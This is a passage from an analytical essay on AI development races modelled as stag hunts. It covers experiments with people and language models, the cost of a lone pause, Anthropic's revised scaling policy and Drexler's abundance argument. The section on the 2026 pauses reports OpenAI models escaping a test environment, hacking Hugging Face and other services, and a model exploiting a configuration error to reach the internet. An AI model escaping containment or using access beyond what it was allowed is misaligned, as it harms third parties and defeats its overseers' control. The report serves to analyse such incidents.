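| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56% |

With a 60 per cent cap, the threshold is almost the same as in the running example, and racing is risk dominant. With a 90 per cent cap, restraint is the better choice even for a player who is 95 per cent sure that the rival will race. Risk dominance therefore predicts much more restraint under the higher cap, but the experiment found no difference. It could have missed a gap of a few percentage points because of sampling error, but not a change from mostly Unsafe to mostly Safe.

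This counts against risk dominance only if people treated the race as a single choice. They may not have, because they chose again in every round after seeing the rival's last move and so could follow conditional strategies.

One such strategy is to choose Unsafe in the first round and then copy the rival's previous move. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player using this strategy wins the race by half a step after a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent cap, the chance of a setback is 10 per cent, and the average payoff is about 99 points instead of 59. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium under any of the three caps when this strategy is available.

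Another strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, the copier falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It gets about 16.6 points, compared with 5.4 for always choosing Safe, and it can't suffer a setback. If this strategy replaces always choosing Safe in the calculation, joint restraint is risk dominant when the cap is above about 59 per cent. The 60 and 90 per cent caps are both above that threshold, so the criterion no longer predicts a switch between them. It still doesn't explain why people chose Unsafe more than half the time.

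When Fernández Domingos and Han compare all four strategies at once, the prediction changes again. With caps of 10 and 60 per cent, players in equilibrium either always choose Unsafe or start with Unsafe and then copy. With a cap of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy. In their evolutionary model of the four strategies, Unsafe play also drops sharply once the cap passes about 60 per cent, unless players' behaviour is very noisy. The experimental results fit the noisy version best.

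### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, with each model controlling both companies. It recorded the choices of 60 companies for each model, or 420 companies in all, and compared them with people's choices in the original experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano 54 per cent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

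The models also reacted differently to the cap. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices, counted over whole races for five of the models and from the second round on for people.

| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
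| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

All three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the cap rose, but the two OpenAI models showed no steady trend. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest.

GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as people but chose its moves differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move from the state of the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the weight in the program's predictions for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano.

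People varied much more than any single model. The researchers sorted the choices into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5 followed only two, and in both of them the two companies chose Safe in the first round.

How a model played depended heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to some models as having one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, as measured, had no detectable effect on their choices. A language model's choices in the race may therefore reflect its prompt more than any stable preference.

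It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly after a move only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but the study does not report the same test for them.

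A model that races in one game may cooperate in another. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 317 stag hunts written as stories about AI risks. On average, the models chose the jointly best option 57 per cent of the time, ranging from 20 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B. Yet in the race, Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe in 73 per cent of the first five rounds. One difference is that the race, unlike a stag hunt, rewards Unsafe in every round whatever the rival does.

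### Races with three to five companies

Adding companies should make restraint harder in this race. If all of them always choose Safe, they share the prize equally, so each company's share shrinks as their number grows. A company that always chooses Unsafe while the others hold back still wins the whole prize. From the payoff rules that Pham and colleagues give, restraint by every company is an equilibrium, among players who keep to one action, only if the cap is above the following values:

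| Companies | Lowest cap at which joint restraint is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 83% |

Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three to five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4 nano chose it between 84 and 87 per cent of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew.

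These races also give some evidence about how a company's position affects its choices. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. When its instructions described a bold executive, the order reversed, to 63 per cent for leaders and 50 per cent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because companies that choose Unsafe more often tend to become leaders. The same problem affects any comparison of leaders and laggards in these experiments, because positions were not assigned at random.

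### From players to laboratories and governments

Experiments like these are most useful for testing claims about behaviour when the payoffs are known. In the experiment with people, raising the cap from 60 to 90 per cent changed nothing, which casts doubt on the idea that greater danger to the racer is enough to produce restraint. The experiment also suggests that one player's Unsafe move makes the other's more likely, as one would expect if companies watch each other closely.

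Only the winner risked a disaster in the experiment, whereas in most formal models of AI races a disaster also harms a player that held back. The results therefore do not show whether people would hold back if racing endangered everyone. The players also could not talk, sign agreements or inspect each other's work.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. Teams often tried to negotiate near the end, but they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments, and hasty agreements often broke down when someone defected. Deception was common. For example, a company might sign a treaty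 against advancing AI without safety research and then secretly break it. The best chances of a good outcome came from building trust over years and from agreements with rigorous verification.

These findings are the recollections of three people who ran the game, not counts of players' choices under controlled conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also explain that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the racing is weak evidence of what real companies would do. The broken agreements are better evidence, because players had to decide for themselves whether to keep their word.

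## How costly is it for one developer or state to restrain alone?

The lone-restraint loss, P − S, is how much less a player gets from holding back than from racing when its rival races. In the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0), a player that keeps to an agreement after its rival has broken it falls from 10 to 0. Racing would have given it 4, so its lone-restraint loss is 4 rather than the full 10.

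Comparing a pause with a company's present position therefore overstates the loss. A company that leads today may lose its lead within weeks even if it develops as fast as it can. Price wars and the danger from rivals' systems may also hurt it whether it races or not. These losses lower P and S equally, so they don't change the difference between them.

For a company, the remaining loss has four parts:

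- revenue, as customers move to rivals with better models
- its lead, or its place close behind the leader
- staff and capital, as researchers and investors move to companies that are still racing
- influence over the rules that governments and other companies adopt

### How fast a lead disappears

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

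First place is therefore short-lived even when everyone races, so a company that pauses briefly gives up only a temporary lead. (A company's lead can outlast a single model's, since its next model may take over the top score.) But a company that pauses stays behind by the length of its pause unless it later develops faster than its rivals. It also misses more progress in each month it pauses than it once would have. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024.

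A company that pauses for long enough also falls behind open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Once a paused company has fallen that far behind the best closed models, its customers can get an equally capable model without paying a developer for access.

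The two averages imply different rates of progress. A gain of 8 points in four months is 24 points a year, while the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. The estimates below use both rates.

### One month, three months, twelve months

Suppose a company's models start level with the best closed models, and its revenue would double every year if it raced along with everyone else. During a pause, its models do not improve. On the low estimate, revenue still grows by 41 per cent a year because the company can still find customers for its existing models. On the high estimate, it wins no new business and loses 5 per cent of its revenue each month to rivals. After the pause, growth returns to normal, but from a lower base than if the company had raced. These growth and loss rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the costs build up.

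| Length of pause | Index points lost | Position against the best open-weight models | Revenue compared with racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1–2 | 6–7 points ahead | 3–10% lower |
| 3 months | 4–6 | 2–4 points ahead | 8–28% lower |
| 12 months | 15–24 | 7–16 points behind | 29–73% lower |

After a three-month pause, the company still has something to sell that customers can't download, but after twelve months it no longer does. The high estimate is therefore more plausible for the longest pause than for the shorter ones. The gap in revenue then lasts until the company catches up, which may never happen.

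Even a small percentage fall in valuation is a large loss at the prices investors have paid. Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. If a pause cut that valuation by 10 per cent, shareholders would lose $96.5 billion, more than the round raised. The company would save some spending on computing during a pause, though less if it had already committed to paying for the capacity.

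If a developer restrained alone, some of its researchers would leave to work on stronger models, but restraint can also attract people. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, one reader complained in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had made career decisions based on that promise.

The effect of restraint on a developer's influence is harder to estimate. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. They add that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Fewer companies might imitate a developer far behind the frontier. But Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause, so a reputation for restraint may have contributed to its influence, although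 the promise had not yet led to a long delay.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, both times after its models had broken out of their limits. In July, its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that smaller-scale training and work on customer products had continued.

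In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported in October that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities.

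OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar developments outside the company. OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments.

These cases provide little evidence about P − S. The two OpenAI pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress, the company would have lost between 1 and 1.6 index points. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is about 7 points wide, so the effect would be too small to detect with the index. OpenAI also kept selling its products throughout the pauses.

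Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, so the companies' experience during those weeks is better evidence about the payoff from joint restraint (R) than about the payoff from restraining alone (S). OpenAI was also repairing a security failure. If it had carried on, another break-in might have harmed it more than the pause did, which would make pausing the better choice whatever its rivals were doing.

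The pauses also did not deter investors from Anthropic's share listing in November. But investors in an AI company are paying for many years of expected growth, which a delay of a few weeks hardly changes.

Anthropic's unilateral postponement of pre-training comes closer to lone restraint. Six weeks of lost progress would be about 2 to 3 index points, or roughly one turn in first place. Any commercial cost would begin only when the delayed model would otherwise have gone on sale.

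### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February 2026 is a better guide to what a company thinks it would lose by restraining alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this commitment.

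Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's earlier promise, often described as unconditional, had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

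Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

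Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to implement. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that found no one could yet meet the security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers.

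Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead, for as long as it believes the lead lasts. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In stag-hunt terms, it would restrain itself when P − S is small or when q, its confidence in its rivals, is close to 1. Both situations may be rare, because leads now tend to last for weeks and a single secretive competitor could prevent the second. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, retains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

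Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gave his own view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He saw no plausible way to meet the old policy's future standards in time without stopping development, potentially for years, or restricting model use so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought this would be a bad idea for Anthropic unless the rest of the industry behaved similarly, which he considered implausible. He also thought a lone pause might not alert the world to the danger, because people might see it as a false alarm without convincing evidence that the risk was high. He left open that a lone pause could someday be the best way to warn the world.

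Karnofsky also wrote that he does not think of the race to powerful AI "as a coordination problem", which differs from Anthropic's diagnosis. If rivals would race even when they were sure of Anthropic's restraint, the game is not a stag hunt, and reassuring them would not produce joint restraint. A collective action problem, by contrast, could be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

Many critics objected more to the change itself than to the reasoning behind it. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that a commitment is not a commitment if its author can change it at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work by encouraging regulation, and that his earlier writing on them had discussed escape clauses. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible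 Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's safety commitments. A LessWrong copy of the post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, saying that he had been right to call the policy empty.

Williams and Freund feared that dropping its promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also argued that if Anthropic sees the problem as one of collective action, it should press harder for regulation.

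The revision affects a rival's decision to restrain mainly by changing q, because a company that has withdrawn one promise to pause will find it harder to convince others that it will keep the next. The revision is weaker evidence about the size of P − S, because Anthropic would profit from continuing whether or not its argument is right. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it.

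### What a state could lose

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) makes the largest claim about what a state loses by restraining alone. It models two states racing to deploy AGI and assumes that the winner dominates the loser militarily, politically and economically, "effectively liquidating the sovereignty of the second mover". In the model, the loser gets almost none of the prize but suffers the same disaster as the winner if the winner loses control of its AI.

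When the expected harm from disaster is the same whether a state deploys first or second, that harm doesn't affect which it prefers, so each state prefers to be first however terrible the disaster. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which a state deploys despite expecting a net loss, and concludes that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work.

The harm cancels out only if someone will deploy anyway. If the rival holds back, a state that deploys creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Tan's payoffs can then form a stag hunt. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a disaster reduces each state's payoff by 500, the AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and the cost of investment is negligible. If neither state deploys, each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of being first, and the threshold depends on how much of the prize the loser gets.

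| Loser's share of the prize | R − T | P − S | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 12.5% | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 20% | 36 | 24 | 40% |
| 40% | 52 | 8 | 13% |

If the loser gets nothing, the threshold is the same as in the running example, and racing is risk dominant. If the loser keeps more than an eighth of the prize, joint restraint becomes risk dominant. Which outcome is risk dominant therefore depends heavily on Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing, which Tan supports with other writers' expectations about AGI.

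A loser may well keep more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a small lead might not bring lasting dominance and that a rival could steal the leader's model. Theft is more plausible given the RAND finding, cited by Anthropic, that the companies cannot yet secure their models against the best state hackers. A state that falls behind can also use open-weight models that are only months old. In June 2026, for instance, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

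But a gap that looks small today could grow. Tan expects AGI to speed up the winner's research, so that the loser keeps falling further behind. One of the danger thresholds in Anthropic's policy is a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. At that speed, a state four months behind would lack progress that once took eight months. Developers may also stop publishing their best models, and a stolen model is of limited use to a state without the computers to run it widely. Nobody has yet observed a lead of this kind, so governments can learn little from chatbots and coding tools about what losing would mean.

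A state's loss from restraining alone also depends on how safe it thinks its rival's AI would be. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own AI would be safer has an extra reason to be first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Anthropic's argument about careless competitors has the same form. Suppose the loser gets nothing, and each state thinks its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe but its rival's only 70 per cent. Restraining alone now means a greater risk of disaster, so P − S rises from 40 to 65 and the threshold from 67 to 76 per cent. Both states can believe their own AI is safer, although at least one must be wrong.

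### From losses to thresholds

The next table uses the company estimates above to convert four ratios of P − S to R − T into belief thresholds. It assumes that a company's value falls in proportion to its revenue and that the gain from matching a rival's restraint is 10 per cent of that value.

| P − S as a multiple of R − T | Belief threshold | Value lost | What might cause such a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
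| 0.25 | 20% | 2.5% | A one-month pause, on the low estimate |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | One month on the high estimate, or three on the low |
| 4 | 80% | 40% | A twelve-month pause, between the two estimates |
| 9 | 90% | 90% | Near-total defeat |

On these figures, a company could reasonably pause for a month with only modest confidence that its rivals would pause too, but would need to be fairly sure of this before pausing for a year. The figures exaggerate the difference, however, because they keep the gain from a joint pause at 10 per cent regardless of its length, although a longer pause leaves more time to make systems safe. If the gain were instead 3 per cent of the company's value for each month, the threshold would be 49 to 77 per cent for a one-month pause and 45 to 67 per cent for a twelve-month one, so the longer pause would be no harder to justify.

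Among the commercial inputs, the loss of existing customers matters more for a long pause than for a short one. Leaving it out reduces the high estimate of the loss from a twelve-month pause from 73 to 50 per cent of revenue. If the gain is again set at 10 per cent, this lowers the threshold only from 88 to 83 per cent.

Estimates of the danger can move the threshold much further. Suppose racing against a restrained rival would raise a company's value by 25 per cent, unless a disaster destroyed the company. If the chance of disaster is 28 per cent, the company gains 10 per cent of its value by matching its rival's restraint. If the chance is 24 per cent, it gains only 5 per cent. Halving the gain raises the threshold as much as doubling the loss from restraining alone. If that loss is 40 per cent, the threshold rises from 80 to 89 per cent. If the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent,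 the company does better by racing even when its rival holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies cannot yet measure danger to within a few percentage points. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

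## Can greater shared abundance alone make restraint the safer choice?

Advanced AI could make the world so much richer that fighting over shares of its wealth would hardly be worth the risk. Eric Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argued that this prospect gives rivals a strong reason to cooperate. In a stag hunt, such abundance would raise R, the payoff from joint restraint. Whether it would also make restraint the safer choice depends on how it changes the other three payoffs.

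### Drexler's argument

Economists call a change *Pareto-preferred* if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A "Paretotopian" future is one that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Drexler returned to the idea in a 2024 essay with the same title as his talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, for his newsletter *AI Prospects*.

Suppose two parties each hold half of all resources, and each gains the same utility from every doubling of its resources, so that utility is logarithmic in resources. The table shows how much each party's utility would change from today's level, in natural logarithms.

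| Total resources | Each party has half | Party with 90% | Party with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 times as large | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 times as large | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

If resources grow by half, a party left with 10 per cent is still much worse off than it is today. If they grow a thousandfold, a party with 10 per cent is far better off than today, and a party that takes 90 per cent gains only about 9 per cent more utility than from an equal split. Trying to take 90 per cent could also start a conflict that destroys the whole gain. Drexler concluded that each party does best by aiming for a division that the others would consider reasonably fair.

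But the advantage of having 90 per cent rather than half is 0.59 in every row. Abundance makes it small only in comparison with the total gain. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote. On a logarithmic scale, going from $100 million to $200 million a year is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, yet most people earning $100,000 would care far more about the smaller raise. Drexler infers that the value of a gain depends on how much people have when they decide, so his argument requires a single decision that covers the whole expansion.

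Resources would have to grow by 50 per cent about 17 times to increase a thousandfold. A company that chooses its pace one model at a time would face a situation closer to the table's middle row than to its last.

### Which payoffs rise

If abundance raises only R in the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0), joint restraint becomes risk dominant once R exceeds 12. At R = 100, restraint is the better choice for a player who thinks its rival is more than about 4 per cent likely to restrain. R rises alone if nobody can have the new wealth unless both players hold back, for instance because only careful development produces AI that works as intended.

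If abundance instead adds the same sum to every payoff, or multiplies them all by the same factor, the belief threshold (q*) stays at two thirds. With 1,000 added to each payoff, a player that restrains alone is very well off with 1,000, but it would have received 1,004 by racing.

With logarithmic utility, a thousandfold expansion of resources that arrives whatever the players do adds 6.91 to every payoff, as long as each outcome divides resources in the same proportions as before. Because every payoff rises by the same amount, q* would stay the same however large the expansion.

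People playing for money sometimes respond to a change in the level of all payoffs. Feltovich and colleagues compared play in three stag hunts that differed only in that level. Differences in behaviour were hard to detect in the first round but grew over time, and the significant ones were in the direction that loss aversion predicts. In *Loss avoidance as selection principle*, Rydval and Ortmann (2004) tested Cachon and Camerer's conjecture that loss aversion leads players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Negative payoffs moved players towards that equilibrium, but not strongly.

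Loss aversion could work for or against restraint. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the running example leaves S at −2 and the others above zero, so only restraint can lose money. Subtracting 9 leaves R at 1 and the others below zero, so racing always loses money and only restraint can avoid a loss. Giving every player the same sum could therefore encourage restraint in the first case, by removing the risk of a loss, and discourage it in the second, by making it possible to race without losing money.

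### How much of the gain must depend on restraint

Most forms of abundance would fall somewhere between raising R alone and raising every payoff equally. Let abundance add A to R. A lone racer captures a share s of that amount, so T rises by sA, and the lone-restraint loss grows by kA. The two amounts that determine the threshold become

R − T = 2 + (1 − s)A and P − S = 4 + kA.

Joint restraint is risk dominant when the first exceeds the second, which means

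A > 2 / (1 − s − k).

If s + k is 1 or more, no amount of abundance is enough.

| s | k | Restraint is risk dominant if A exceeds | Threshold at A = 10 | Threshold at A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 36% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 48% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | 56% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 57% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Never | 75% | 82% |
| 1 | 0 | Never | 67% | 67% |

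In the row with s = 0.9 and k = 0.5, abundance makes restraint harder. The threshold rises from 67 per cent without abundance to 82 per cent at A = 100, even though each player then receives 110 from joint restraint.

The two shares are unlikely to be independent. If both players race, each may have an even chance of getting what a lone racer would get, while a player that restrains alone gets none of the new wealth. P then rises by sA/2 and S stays the same, so k is half of s, and s + k is below 1 only if s is below two thirds. Abundance can then make restraint risk dominant only if a player that races alone should expect to lose, through accidents, war or some penalty, more than a third of the new wealth it would have had under joint restraint.

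A lone racer might also get more than it would have had under joint restraint. If it took both players' shares and ran no risk, s would be 2, and T would exceed R once A exceeded 2, making the game a prisoner's dilemma. Drexler answers that a second fortune is worth much less than the first.

### Diminishing returns to wealth

To see how far that answer goes, suppose resources grow by a factor X. If both players restrain, they share the result equally. If either races, there is a probability p of a disaster or war that leaves both with only what they have today. Otherwise the winner takes 90 per cent and the loser 10 per cent, and two racers are equally likely to win. With logarithmic utility, this gives

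R − T = p ln X − 0.59(1 − p) and P − S = 1.10(1 − p).

Abundance raises the first amount, because a racer puts more at risk, but doesn't affect the second. If p is 20 per cent, T exceeds R until resources grow more than tenfold. Beyond that the game is a stag hunt, and joint restraint becomes risk dominant when resources have grown about 850-fold, so Drexler's thousandfold expansion is just enough. If p is 10 per cent, resources would have to grow almost four-million-fold for joint restraint to become risk dominant.

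The result depends on how much the loser gets. A loser with 10 per cent of a thousandfold expansion would be 200 times as rich as it is today. In the last column of the next table, the winner instead takes all the new wealth and the loser keeps only what it already has. Both columns are for a thousandfold expansion.

| Probability of disaster | Threshold if the loser gets 10% of everything | Threshold if the loser gets nothing new |
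|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 98% |
| 20% | 49% | 79% |
| 30% | 32% | 63% |
| 50% | 15% | 38% |

If the loser gets nothing new, both s and k are large, and joint restraint can become risk dominant only when p is above one third. A disaster that left both players poorer than today would lower every threshold in the table, but because of greater danger, not greater abundance.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that people can have enough of some things, which should weaken the temptation to grab more. Having enough also weakens the reason to restrain. In the row above with s = 0.5, k = 0 and A = 100, the payoffs are 110, 58, 4 and 0. If these are amounts of wealth, a player that values every unit equally has a threshold of 7 per cent, and one that values wealth by its square root has a threshold of 41 per cent. A player that wants nothing beyond 20 units is equally satisfied with 58 and 110,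 so it gains nothing by matching its rival's restraint. It still loses by restraining alone, which leaves it with 0 instead of 4, so its threshold is 100 per cent.

### The fear of losing

*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) gives payoffs for two great powers that can either cooperate or seek domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each gets "±100?". The victor gains only 5 points over cooperation because, in Drexler's view, there is already so much for everyone.

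Drexler writes that the two powers would cooperate if they had confidence in each other and made informed, rational choices. But a power certain of its rival's cooperation would still do better by seeking domination, because T is 100 and R is 95. If two powers that both seek domination are equally likely to win, P is 0 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

A small risk of war is enough to make the game a stag hunt. Suppose that whenever either power seeks domination, war breaks out with probability f and leaves both with −100. T then falls to 100 − 200f, which is below R when f exceeds 2.5 per cent. Without abundance, if joint cooperation only preserved the present, with a payoff of 0, f would have to exceed 50 per cent. Abundance therefore makes joint restraint an equilibrium at a much lower risk of war.

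Greater shared abundance raises the payoff from joint restraint, R, but does not reduce the loss from restraining alone, which is 100 × (1 − f), where f is the risk of war. Joint restraint is risk dominant only if that risk is above 35 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without abundance. If the risk is 10 per cent, a power gains 15 by matching its rival's restraint and loses 90 by restraining alone, so it needs to be 86 per cent sure that its rival will also show restraint.

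The −100 stands for defeat, in which a country may lose its security and its power to govern itself. Greater wealth under joint restraint does not make defeat less frightening. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, also from 2025, Drexler warns that a state that believes it is losing may see an existential threat and resort to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear weapons.

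### Goods that depend on rank

Some things are valuable only in comparison with what others have. Status is one example, and military power is another, since two countries that both double their forces may be no safer than before. Suppose being ahead is worth V to a player and being behind costs it V. A lone racer gets ahead and a lone restrainer falls behind, so the gain from matching restraint shrinks by V and the lone-restraint loss grows by V. Joint restraint in the running example is then risk dominant only if

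A > (2 + 2V) / (1 − s − k).

With s = 0.5 and k = 0, a V of 5 raises the abundance needed from 4 to 24. If V grows with abundance, for instance because new wealth pays for new weapons, it adds to both s and k, and there may be no level that is enough.

Drexler suggested that abundance could eliminate poverty while preserving everyone's relative wealth, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people having only orbital spacecraft. That could satisfy those content with their present rank, but not a state or company that hopes to overtake its rival. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler also admits that the gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If crushing an adversary were worth another 20 points to the victor, the risk of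 war needed to make the game a stag hunt would rise from 2.5 to about 11 per cent.

### Growing stakes and how players learn

Higher stakes can also lead to different outcomes depending on how players learn. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (Golman and Page, 2009) compares two ways of learning in a large population. Belief-based learners switch to the action with the highest payoff against the current population. Cultural learners copy players who are doing better than average, as in the replicator dynamics.

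In a game with only two actions, both rules lead to the same equilibrium from any given start, so Golman and Page gave players more. In a simple version of their model, the actions are:

- *Safe action*: always pays c.
- *Effective cooperation*: pays 1 plus β times the share of players who do the same.
- *Naive cooperation*: pays 1 minus γ times the share of predators.
- *Predation*: pays γ times the share of naive cooperators.

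An agreement to share safety research might be naive in this sense if a company could use its rivals' results to race faster.

As β grows without limit, cultural learners reach effective cooperation from almost any starting point, however fast γ grows. But belief-based learners almost always end up choosing the safe action if γ grows faster than β. An example with c = 2, β = 10 and γ = 100 shows why.

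| Action | Share of players | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 30% | 2 |
| Effective cooperation | 30% | 4 |
| Naive cooperation | 30% | −9 |
| Predation | 10% | 30 |

Predation has the highest payoff, so belief-based learners switch to it from every other action. Naive and effective cooperation decline at the same rate until only 2 per cent of players use each. With so few naive cooperators left, predation has a payoff of 2, the same as the safe action, and effective cooperation has a payoff of only 1.2. All the players then move to the safe action.

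Cultural learners also copy the predators at first. But they copy effective cooperators too, because effective cooperators earn more than the average payoff of 2.1. Predators gain exactly what naive cooperators lose, so predation does not change the average, however large γ is. Effective cooperators therefore stay above the average and keep spreading. The naive cooperators die out, leaving the predators nothing to take, and effective cooperation spreads to everyone.

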